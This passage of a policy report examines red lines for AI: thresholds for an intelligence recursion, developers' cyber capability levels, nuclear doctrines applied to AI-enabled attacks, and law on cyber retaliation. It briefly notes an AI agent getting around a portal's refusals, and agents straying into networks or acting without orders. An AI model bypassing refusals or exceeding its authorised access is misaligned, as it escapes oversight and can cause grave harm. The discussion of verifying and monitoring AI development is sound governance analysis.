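A severe punishment keeps the rival out of the uncertain zone because each step into it would, on average, lose the rival more than it gains. If the punishment is mild, the extra risk is worth taking, and the rival has no reason to stop once it has entered. In this example, the rival's behavior changes at a punishment of 40. Ambiguity therefore suits nuclear threats better than threats of modest sanctions. The example doesn't cover a rival that misreads the vagueness as a sign that nobody will respond.

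A threat can also be clear about what is forbidden but vague about the response. Obama's warning to Syria set a recognisable limit while leaving Washington some choice about how to respond.

After a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, President Obama prepared to strike Syria for crossing his red line on chemical weapons, but then held back. Critics still cite the episode as proof that American threats were empty. The threat did, however, win a partial concession. Before it faded, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan under which Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons. Investigators later found that Syrian forces used chemical weapons again after the agreement.

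Governments can also avoid enforcing a red line by moving it. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that constantly shifting red lines "gravely corrodes" the credibility of the governments that draw them.

A line may still have some effect after someone has crossed it safely. Russia's warnings did not stop Western countries from supplying Ukraine with tanks, F-16 aircraft and longer-range missiles, but they seem to have slowed that aid. *Averting acute escalation* finds that Russia's nuclear intimidation had some success in limiting Western military aid. This gives some support to an essay published by Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, which disputes some commentators' conclusion that Western countries could now do almost anything.

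### Testing one line: the start of an intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw their red line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AIs "fully autonomously" engineer the next generation. At first sight this line resembles "no gas", because either people are designing the next AI or they aren't.

A company could easily get around the word "fully". For example, a laboratory could replace a thousand researchers with AI agents but keep ten people to approve the experiments. If the ten approved nearly everything, the laboratory might move almost as fast as one with no people, yet it would not have crossed the threshold.

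A government might therefore choose a lower threshold, based on how much of the research AI does. It could use a measure that Anthropic published in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, so Anthropic was not reporting a recursion.

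This share is changing so quickly that it is hard to use as a threshold. If it kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would reach a threshold of 50 per cent about six months after August. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then very fast, and a curve of that shape drawn through the same two points passes 50 per cent in less than two months. A rival government could hardly plan a response around such an uncertain date.

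A foreign government would also have to trust the number. Anthropic says it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had done. That may be a sensible way for a company to track its own progress, but a foreign government would want an independent check. The threat of an attack would also give the company a reason to report a lower number. A high figure might impress investors today, but if reaching 50 per cent would prompt sabotage, managers could have a person sign off on more projects and call the work "assisted".

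Several kinds of outsider could check the figure, with very different chances of success:

- **Independent evaluators inside the company** could do it best. If they reviewed 200 randomly chosen projects and found that Claude had led 26 per cent of them, the margin of error from sampling would be only about six points. They would still have to agree on what "leads" means when a person chooses the goal and Claude plans and runs the experiments.
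- **The American government** could demand the same records, but China would have little reason to believe its report.
- **A foreign intelligence service** might steal internal documents or recruit an employee. It could then estimate the share for itself, but it could not reveal its evidence without losing the source.
- **Inspectors with power meters and chip registers** could learn very little. A training run draws the same electricity whether a person or an AI designed it.

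Another approach is to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) lists AI that can automate AI research or "dramatically accelerate" it as a potential tripwire. A rival could look for this acceleration by testing each new model when it is released, but a company could hide it by keeping its best models to itself.

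Altman's tripwires suggest a more practical threshold, the exclusion of resident inspectors from the main laboratories. Inspectors could not stop a recursion, just as the garrisons could not have held West Berlin. But a government that wanted to hide a recursion would probably have to shut them out, and everyone would recognise that act on the day it happened, even though the recursion itself was gradual. This works only if both sides first agree to admit inspectors and somebody responds when they are shut out. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb less than four years later.

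The start of a recursion is therefore a reasonable threshold for demanding an explanation or an inspection, since a false alarm would do little harm. It is a poor trigger for the more violent steps on the MAIM escalation ladder, because a government that attacked on the basis of an estimated percentage could not show the world, or even itself, that the rival had crossed the threshold.

### The thresholds that AI developers set

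AI companies have written their own thresholds, which are more detailed than anything governments have announced. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, compared the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks.

OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

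Other companies set different thresholds. Amazon asks whether a model would let a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, discover valuable new flaws and automate their use. Meta starts from outcomes such as large-scale fraud. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, xAI was relying on a basic policy of refusing dangerous requests and had not yet set a cyber threshold. Nvidia had not specified one either.

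Karnofsky suggested how to choose tripwires, which are the "if" in commitments of the form "if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place", with the model delayed if necessary. The capability has to create a plausible danger that is hard to guard against, and should be one that might appear fairly soon. The possible damage must also be very high. He looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

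He counts only the damage that would remain after society has had time to react, which excludes some obvious dangers. AI might make fraud much easier, for instance, but early losses would push banks to improve their defences. Meta does include fraud, and a company can reasonably disagree with him on this.

Karnofsky would pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. In one example, the AI guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no better test would be left to show this. He therefore thinks developers should assume a strong possibility of danger if a model passes.

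Jackson and colleagues think tests of an AI's abilities are too narrow a basis for a threshold. They propose a Bayesian network, a model that combines many uncertain pieces of evidence into a probability and updates it as new evidence arrives. They try the method on phishing, where criminals trick people into giving up passwords. The estimate has to reflect what the AI can do, what attackers do with it, and how well defenders respond. They also want thresholds expressed in numbers, so people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

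This advice is good for a company but hard for hostile states to apply. A probability that moves a little with each new test is the kind of limit that Schelling thought enemies would fail to share. People inside a company who broadly trust each other can argue about whether the answer is 8 or 12 per cent, but two rival governments would each have an interest in a different answer.

### Why a company's threshold is not a state's

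On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Path to Astra*, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical cyber level, the most serious threshold in its framework. Reaching that threshold led OpenAI to tighten safeguards and release the model only to selected customers at first, starting two days after the announcement, with limits on who could use its full hacking abilities.

If China had also used "Critical" as its threshold for a response, OpenAI's announcement would have given China grounds to attack an American company that had not attacked anyone. The next developer to reach that level would probably not have disclosed it.

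The two kinds of threshold also need different amounts of proof. Suppose a model might cause 100 units of harm, and either safeguards or an attack on the datacentre would prevent it. If the safeguards have downsides equal to 5 units of harm, they are worth having once the chance of harm is above 5 per cent. If the attack would do 60 units of harm, through retaliation and damage to innocent people, the chance has to exceed 60 per cent. At 30 per cent, the company should restrict its model, but the foreign government should not attack. Karnofsky's rule of assuming danger after a limit eval makes sense for the company because the downsides of caution are fairly small, but a state that followed the same rule would attack on suspicion.

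The companies' thresholds also cover little of what a state needs to know. They describe what a model can do, regardless of who owns it. A state deciding whether to respond has to ask who used the model, against what, and on whose orders. An attack using a model well below "Critical" could matter far more to it than a "Critical" model that is kept secure. International law starts from what the attacker did, as the rules on armed attack show. Karnofsky says his paper does not address enforcement.

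Governments could still use the companies' work. An announcement like OpenAI's might oblige the developer's government to brief rival governments on who has access to the unrestricted model. The response threshold could then be a later act that others have some chance of recognising, such as a military hacking unit using that model to break into another country's hospitals or power stations.

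## When an AI-enabled attack could bring a nuclear response

Under the stated policies of some nuclear powers, a cyberattack could already bring a nuclear response. Of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, only China promises never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all leave open the possibility of using them first after some non-nuclear attacks. None of the four mentions AI in its conditions, so whether an AI-enabled attack would qualify depends on wording that officials wrote with other threats in mind.

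### What the nuclear powers have declared

In 2018 the first Trump administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on the population, infrastructure and warning systems, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026). In 2022 the Biden administration limited this to a "narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", as Liang recounts in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (2026). It also hoped to eventually declare that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, but never did.

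The second Trump administration appears to have returned to the 2018 wording. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no new posture review and thought the earlier policy "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). In August he and Admiral Richard Correll, head of Strategic Command, confirmed the policy would not change while they reviewed nuclear strategy and forces.

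Britain says that only "extreme circumstances of self-defence", its own or a NATO ally's, could lead it to use nuclear weapons. It promises not to use them against countries that have none and keep their non-proliferation obligations. In 2021 it reserved the right to review that promise if "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact" to chemical or biological weapons made this necessary, and it repeated the reservation in 2025. The reservation doesn't threaten a nuclear response to a cyberattack. It also doesn't affect Russia or China, because the promise never covered nuclear-armed states.

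France would defend its "vital interests" against nuclear or non-nuclear aggression by a state. Its presidents have always refused to define those interests. "Our red lines are not clear. They cannot be," Emmanuel Macron said in March 2026. A state that misjudged these lines might first face a single nuclear warning strike, which France says it would not repeat.

Russia's doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024, is more specific. Russia may use nuclear weapons after an attack with weapons of mass destruction, or after conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory. It may also consider using them if an adversary interferes with important state or military infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". A non-physical attack, such as a cyberattack, could meet that last condition.

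China renewed its no-first-use pledge in November 2025 and urged the other nuclear powers to give up first-use policies. The pledge would be hardest to keep if a non-nuclear attack were destroying the forces China needs to retaliate.

The table applies these policies to three hypothetical attacks by a nuclear-armed state. A "yes" means the attack fits the policy's wording, but the leader would still decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons.

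| State attacked | AI-enabled attack on the power grid, with many deaths | AI-enabled attack that disables nuclear warning or command systems | Release of a deadly germ designed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, if the damage is great enough to be "strategic" | Yes | Yes, if it threatens the population on a large scale |
| Britain | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| France | Possibly, if the president thinks vital interests are at stake | Possibly, on the same condition | Possibly, on the same condition |
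| Russia | Unclear, because computer code may not count as a conventional weapon | Yes | Yes, as a weapon of mass destruction |
| China | No | No | No |

The policies also differ on who must be responsible for an attack. France's policy refers only to attacks by states, so it should not apply to an AI agent acting without orders, provided the French president believes nobody gave the order. Russia treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part in or supports it. If an American ally without nuclear weapons used an American model against Russian warning systems, Russia could therefore blame both countries.

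### Why nuclear command and control is the most dangerous target

A leader warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide whether to launch before they land. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) points out that other crises might allow days or weeks. If a sensor fails in the minutes after a warning, it may have broken, or an enemy may have blinded it to hide an attack.

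An intruder who wants to copy data from an early-warning network has to get inside it, and once there could probably also do some damage. A government that discovers foreign code in the network can study what the code does, but it may have no way to find out whether the intruder planned only to spy or also to do damage.

In 2018 James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, described a related problem called entanglement. Many warning and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for instance, can detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. In a conventional war, an enemy might attack the satellites only to help its conventional missiles get through, and American leaders might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. Jiang (2026), a security scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, sees AI as adding to the entanglement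 already present in space and cyberspace.

The same accident can look more like an attack in a crisis than in quieter times. Suppose that one in ten of the intrusions a government discovers during a crisis is preparation for an attack and the rest are spying. On a given night, an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of knocking out a particular sensor, while a spy has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it by mistake. If the sensor fails that night, the chance that the intruder is an attacker rises from 10 to about 85 per cent. In quieter times, when only one intrusion in a hundred is preparation for an attack, the same failure would raise the chance from 1 to about 34 per cent.

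AI agents could make such accidents more common. Just as OpenAI's agent got around the Medicare portal's refusals, an agent that a spy agency sent into an ordinary military network might find its way into a nuclear one, especially if the two share equipment.

Shanahan, a retired American general, also worries about AI that a country puts into its own systems. When he wrote, he had seen no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command. But leaders depend on intelligence reports, conventional sensors and other related systems, and he thinks AI is all but certain to enter those. An error could then pass from one system to the next. The president might not know that an AI had shaped an assessment, and people under stress tend to trust machines too much.

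RAND's study for the British Foreign Office examines the effects of attacks on AI, both in the armed forces and in critical infrastructure. Most research on military AI and stability instead examines what will happen if the AI works. The more leaders rely on AI, the more harm an attack on it can do, but proposals for governing military AI rarely deal with this problem.

Several things make a disaster less likely. The United States looks for confirmation of a missile launch from both satellites and radar, so an intruder who blinded or fooled one would not necessarily fool the other. Nuclear powers have also spied on each other for decades without starting a nuclear war. Those with secure submarines do not have to respond immediately.

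The United States could also make its intrusions look less threatening by putting less emphasis on "damage limitation", which means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. American forces have traditionally had to prepare for this. A country planning such a strike would want to disable the enemy's command systems first, so China has good reason to fear any American code it finds in its command systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Colby wants to give damage limitation less emphasis without necessarily dropping it. If he succeeded and China believed the change was real, an intrusion would be weaker evidence of a coming attack. But a change of plans is hard to verify, and China would still face the same American missiles.

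### Whether it matters that the attacker used AI

Soldiers and officials might react more strongly to an attack because AI was behind it. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, tested this with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist through interviews, scenarios and an off-the-record workshop in Washington. Its paper *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* describes a workshop scenario in which an enemy attacked the Baltic region, using AI to overwhelm the defences with drones. Participants ranked NATO's possible responses by how likely each seemed to escalate the conflict.

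Participants preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming the drones' signals. Their next choices were physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Their last choice was a nuclear explosion designed to produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can wreck electronics over a wide area. They considered this highly escalatory, and politically unacceptable as a way to repel an attack over NATO territory.

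The Atlantic Council concluded that the nuclear threshold depends on an attack's target, physical damage and casualties, and that using AI does not by itself raise or lower it. This agrees with the declared policies, under which a government could treat a blackout caused by an AI agent the same way as one caused by human hackers.

The workshop is fairly weak evidence for a wider claim, though. Its participants discussed what NATO should do about drones over its own territory, where a nuclear pulse would also damage NATO's equipment, not how Russia or China would react to an intruder in a nuclear network. People at a workshop also have time to think and know they aren't under attack.

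AI could still matter indirectly by making it harder to judge an attack's target and damage. The report warns that complicated AI systems can fail in ways that are difficult to distinguish from foreign interference. It also describes a less likely but more dangerous scenario in which AI-enabled weapons give one side such an advantage that the other starts to treat nuclear pulses as a normal way to fight. A country might then use a nuclear weapon because it was losing to AI-enabled weapons, even if no single AI-enabled attack had crossed its threshold.

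### Whether anybody would believe the threat

The obvious objection to threatening a nuclear response to a cyberattack is that a sane leader wouldn't carry it out. Engineers may be able to restore a power grid that the attack shut down, and the government may have blamed the wrong country. If the attacker was Russia or China, a nuclear response could bring nuclear retaliation.

Colby makes a similar point about large nuclear strikes in general. He said in August that they could bring "a catastrophe whose costs are way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about" (Liang, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026). He thought it more plausible that political leaders would refuse to order them.

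Defenders of ambiguity reply that an attacker can't be sure whether an attack would bring a nuclear response. Britain says its vagueness complicates an aggressor's calculations. Macron argues that a rigid guarantee to France's allies would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty.

Arithmetic supports them up to a point. Suppose an attack would gain the attacker 10 units and nuclear retaliation would do it 10,000 units of harm. If restraint carries no risk, the inequality from the start of this report implies that a chance of retaliation just above 0.1 per cent is enough to deter, so the threat can work even on an attacker who thinks it is almost certainly a bluff.

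But holding back may also carry some risk of nuclear retaliation, because of false alarms and stray AI agents, and even a tiny risk matters when the punishment is so large. Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and retaliation would mean a loss of 10,000. If attacking brings a 1 per cent chance of retaliation and holding back brings a 0.95 per cent chance, attacking adds only 5 to the expected loss, so deterrence fails. Vague threats can make this worse if governments use them to cover more kinds of accident.

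The 1991 Gulf War offers evidence both for and against the idea that nuclear threats can deter non-nuclear attacks. President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of severe retaliation if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oilfields. Iraq didn't use its chemical weapons against the American-led forces, and many people credit the implied nuclear threat. But Iraq did set fire to the oilfields, and Bush did not respond with nuclear weapons. He had privately decided against using them. The threat may have been believable only for the worst of these acts. Iraq may also have had military reasons not to use its chemical weapons.

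Ukrainian drones struck Russia's strategic forces in June 2025, about seven months after Putin approved the new doctrine. Moscow could have argued that the strike disrupted its ability to retaliate, but it did not use nuclear weapons. Most of Russia's nuclear forces were untouched, so the case is weak evidence of what Putin would do if he thought he was about to lose them all.

In 2000, the political scientist Scott Sagan described another danger, which he called the commitment trap. A president who has hinted at nuclear retaliation, and whose country is then attacked, may feel obliged to carry out the threat to protect the country's reputation. The threat makes an attack less likely but makes nuclear war more likely if the attack comes anyway. With AI, an attack might happen without anyone having decided on it, in which case the threat could not have deterred anyone.

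Colby wants smaller nuclear options that a president might be willing to use. Correll says they would discourage other countries from using battlefield nuclear weapons, and he also wants to expand the president's non-nuclear options, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Smaller weapons would make the threat of a nuclear response to a cyberattack somewhat more credible. But they would not help identify the attacker, and an enemy might not accept that the exchange was meant to stay small. The non-nuclear options seem more useful against most AI-enabled attacks.

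On this evidence, a nuclear threat is fairly credible against an attack that kills people on a huge scale or is about to disable a country's nuclear forces, but much less credible against a week-long blackout. The victim may have only minutes to recognise either of the first two attacks.

### Red lines around nuclear systems

In September 2026 two members of a US-China dialogue proposed rules that might prevent the worst misunderstandings. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit red lines to stop AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also proposed protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has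 publicly endorsed the proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

These rules would leave a large gap. A general who ordered an AI agent to break into the other side's nuclear command network would still be following Sisson's rule, because a human started the attack. The country under attack would see the same intrusion whether or not a person had approved it, and would have no quick way to check.

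The rules could still help afterwards. Today a government can offer the excuse that its agent acted alone. If both governments had promised never to let an agent do that, a government that used this excuse would be admitting that it broke its promise. Each would then have more reason to control its agents.

The simpler limit, which would ban AI agents from nuclear command networks even if a human ordered them in, would prevent more harm. Intelligence agencies would resist it because they want early warning of the other side's plans. The two countries would also have to agree on where those networks begin. Entanglement makes that difficult, and a country might not want to give its rival a list of the systems it most needs to protect. The two countries could start with a few systems that both already know about, such as early-warning satellites.

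Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, both countries could claim to be keeping the promise even if one required a person to approve every step of an operation and the other had a person approve the mission and left the rest to the AI.

### What leaders have promised about human control

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in a nonbinding joint statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, in a paper that did not mention AI. Congress has since made it American policy that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration promised in May 2026 to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, according to the Arms Control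 Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*.

These promises are easy to make, since few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to launch. But Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have not yet formally ruled out letting AI make that decision. It still considers AI and nuclear weapons a more promising subject for agreement than many others, partly because armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for diplomats to keep up.

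Trump and Xi seemed to go further at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also put it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

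This agreement would cover far more than the Lima statement, but it would be harder to hold either government to it. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Without that explanation, a person who glanced at a screen and pressed "approve" would arguably count as human involvement.

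Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to a written declaration in Shenzhen, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. The dialogue would be an obvious place to discuss keeping AI agents out of nuclear networks, though the leaders set no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

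## When an AI-enabled cyberattack justifies a response

Few AI-enabled cyberattacks would be serious enough to bring a nuclear response. After most, the victim's government would choose among milder options, from expelling diplomats to bombing the building where the hackers work. International law limits which of these it may use, mainly according to how much harm the attack did.

Diplomats wrote the relevant rules with armies in mind. The most thorough attempt to apply them to cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts convened by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The manual is not legally binding, but government lawyers often use it as a starting point.

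### The steps up to an armed attack

The lowest of the three steps is unlawful intervention. A state intervenes unlawfully when it coerces another state on a matter the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as how to run its elections or its health service. Ordinary spying usually doesn't count, because the spy takes information without forcing the victim to do anything. In 2022 Suella Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, said cyber operations that could qualify as unlawful intervention included disabling hospital computer systems and disrupting supplies of essential medicines.

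Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the use of force. Under the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as a use of force. An operation that kills people or wrecks machinery will nearly always qualify. For less obvious cases, the manual lists factors that governments are likely to weigh. The most important is severity, and others include how quickly and directly the harm followed, how measurable it is, and how closely a state was involved.

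An armed attack is the most serious use of force, and Article 51 of the UN Charter gives its victim the right of self-defence. The phrase "scale and effects" comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on the Contras. The court held that the United States had used force by arming and training the rebels, but that supplying weapons to rebels was not an armed attack. The American government has never accepted this distinction and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. Two allies could therefore agree on what a cyberattack did and still disagree about whether they may respond with force.

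| Step | Cyber example | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful intervention | A foreign state shuts down hospital computers to force a change of policy | Take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts short of force, such as disabling the attacker's servers |
| Use of force | Malware wrecks a few industrial machines | The same, though the United States would also claim a right of self-defence |
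| Armed attack | An intruder opens a dam and drowns a town | Use force in self-defence, if it is necessary and proportionate |

The hardest cases are attacks that stop something from working without physically damaging it, such as locking a hospital's records. The Tallinn Manual reports that its experts could not agree on whether such an attack could count as an armed attack if its consequences were bad enough. France said in 2019 that it could. Even for Stuxnet, which did break machinery, the experts agreed only that it was a use of force and were divided over whether it was also an armed attack.

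These rules also conflict with deterrence by punishment. A state may use force in self-defence to stop an attack or prevent the next one, but not to punish an attack that has finished. Countermeasures are meant to make the other state stop or pay for the damage. Deterrence works best if the attacker expects to suffer even after the attack is over. A government that retaliates a month later may therefore strengthen deterrence but break the law, unless it can show that more attacks are coming. The law allows it some time to find out who was responsible.

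All three steps assume that a state was behind the attack. If an AI agent acted without orders, the victim may have to rely on a plea of necessity. Under the Tallinn Manual, a state could act against a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, whoever caused it, if there is no other way to protect that interest. Australia could use this argument to disable a foreign server from which such an agent was attacking its hospitals, without accusing the server's home country of wrongdoing. The plea is narrow and would not cover an agent that only read some statistics.

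### What NATO has said

NATO declared in 2014 that a cyberattack could lead it to invoke Article 5 of its founding treaty, under which an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. In 2021 it added that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might also amount to an armed attack. Its 2022 Strategic Concept repeats that a single set of malicious cyber activities, or several together, could reach that level.

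NATO has never said how much damage a cyberattack must cause to trigger collective defence, and its members would decide case by case. Even if they invoked it, the treaty would require each ally to take only "such action as it deems necessary". The European Leadership Network complains that the allies seem to have had no serious discussion of where the threshold lies.

Albania came close to testing NATO's threshold for collective defense in 2022, when it considered invoking Article 5 after Iranian hackers disrupted its government's online services. It cut diplomatic relations with Iran instead. A vague threshold works best when the punishment would be severe, and a hostile government could reasonably conclude from Albania's choice that attacks of this size will not bring severe punishment. The vagueness probably does more to discourage attacks that would kill people.

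### Whether people judge the damage or the weapon

A threshold based on scale and effects depends on how much damage an attack does, whereas the nuclear threshold depends on the weapon used. In a 2019 study in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested which kind of threshold Americans apply to cyberattacks.

Kreps and Schneider had participants read about an attack on an American power plant and say how they would want the United States to retaliate. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider, 2018) describes the nine versions of the attack, which combined cyber, conventional or nuclear means with economic damage, deaths or radioactive fallout. In an earlier article for Good Authority, Kreps and Schneider reported answers from almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labour market.

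| How the attacker killed thousands of Americans | Support for retaliatory airstrikes |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42% |
| Conventional attack | 55% |
| Nuclear attack | 62% |

People were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack even though the death toll was comparable. If the participants were spread evenly, only about 120 read each version, and a 13-point gap between groups that size is barely larger than chance could explain. But Kreps and Schneider also found the difference across their scenarios, which makes it more believable. They suggest that Americans may have been unable to imagine a cyberattack killing thousands, since none ever had. If so, the public might become more willing to retaliate after the first cyberattack that killed that many people.

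A later experiment partly contradicts them. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel professionally made television reports of terrorist attacks on railways. The reports varied in whether the attack was cyber or conventional and whether anyone died. When nobody died, support for a military response was much lower after a cyberattack than after a conventional one, but when people died it was just as high. Shandler and colleagues call this a lethality threshold.

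The two studies disagree about deadly cyberattacks, possibly because their methods differed. One gave people a written description and left them to imagine the deaths, while Shandler and colleagues showed them the deaths in a news report and said the attackers were terrorists. Their result seems the better guide to how the public would react to a real attack, because people would see that attack on the news too.

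In a study of Americans described in Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that support for harsher retaliation rose as people judged the attack to be more severe, with "no bright line" marking a threshold. Whether the target was a hospital, a business or the military mattered less than the fact that an attack had happened. People preferred to retaliate with a cyberattack and accepted escalation only under some conditions.

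Certainty about the culprit also matters. *Cyberattacks and Public Opinion*, a study of 2,025 Americans, found that they were less willing to support retaliation when officials were less sure who was responsible, though they were readier to give the benefit of the doubt to friendly countries than to rivals. Americans would therefore probably be less patient if an AI agent strayed out of a Chinese laboratory than if it strayed out of a British one. Shandler and colleagues found that anger, more than fear, drove the demand for retaliation, and they cite research showing that angry people may want to punish someone even when they don't know who did it.

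Judging by this evidence on public opinion, a threat to answer a deadly cyberattack with force is fairly believable. A threat to answer mere disruption with force is much less believable, even if the scale and effects of the disruption would legally justify it. A government that wants to protect services such as hospital booking systems should threaten something its public would support, such as a cyberattack on the servers the attackers used. Leaders don't always follow public opinion, but Kreps and Schneider mention war games in which American decision-makers were more likely to ignore cyberattacks than to answer them with military force.

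A lethality threshold also requires proof that the attack killed someone. Shandler and colleagues open with the case of a German patient who died in 2020 after a cyberattack forced her transfer to another hospital. Investigators later concluded they could not show that the delay had caused her death.

### Whether deterrence works below the threshold

Western governments have repeatedly warned that cyberattacks would have consequences and then imposed only mild ones. Kello (2021), in *Cyber legalism*, calls this a "punishment problem". The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues that defence alone has proved inadequate and calls for real consequences for the states, companies and individuals responsible. Leaders' uncertainty may be one reason for the mild responses. Kaminska (2021), in *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*, links it to America's tolerance of cyberattacks.

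In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Joseph Nye argues that people who dismiss cyber deterrence define it too narrowly. A state can be deterred by strong defences, by norms that would damage its reputation if it broke them, or by economic ties that would make it suffer along with its victim. For example, a Chinese attack that wrecked the American economy would also ruin many Chinese exporters. Nye calls these ties entanglement, a term that nuclear strategists use differently, for the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems. Economic ties deter an attacker even if nobody identifies it, but they do little to restrain an isolated country such as North Korea.

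Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that states should not rely on deterrence against cyberattacks below the level of armed conflict. They argue that networks keep states in constant contact and always contain some weakness a rival can exploit, so a state that waits to be attacked and then threatens punishment will lose a little every day. They accept that deterrence can still work against cyberattacks as grave as an armed attack. Below that level, they want states to keep fixing their own weaknesses and exploiting their rivals' without waiting for an incident.

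The United States has largely adopted this approach, which it calls persistent engagement. Its related policy of "defend forward" aims to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source" (quoted in Schneider 2020, *Thresholds in Cyberspace*). In 2018 American hackers knocked a Russian troll farm offline on the day of the midterm elections. The operation worked, but The Washington Post reported a year later that there was no evidence it had dissuaded Moscow from further cyberattacks. Persistence theorists could fairly reply that they wanted to stop the troll farm's work that day and never promised that doing so would deter later attacks.

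It is hard to say whether deterrence prevents cyberattacks. Nobody has shut down a large part of the American power grid with one, but that could be because rivals fear punishment, lack the ability, or have had no reason to try. A Cato Institute analysis of cyber actions between 2000 and 2016 found that attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. *Beyond Punishment* criticizes governments for using doubts about deterrence to justify continuous or even pre-emptive action when nobody knows whether cyber deterrence works. Nobody knows whether persistent engagement works either.

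Schneider identifies a problem with the American position that neither theory solves. Washington wants a low threshold beneath which its own operations in other countries' networks will not bring a violent response, and a high one that others dare not cross when they attack the United States. Rivals may see this as hypocrisy, particularly if the same code looks like routine disruption to the country that planted it and preparation for war to the country that found it. She suggests that the United States might promise not to launch a strategic cyberattack first.

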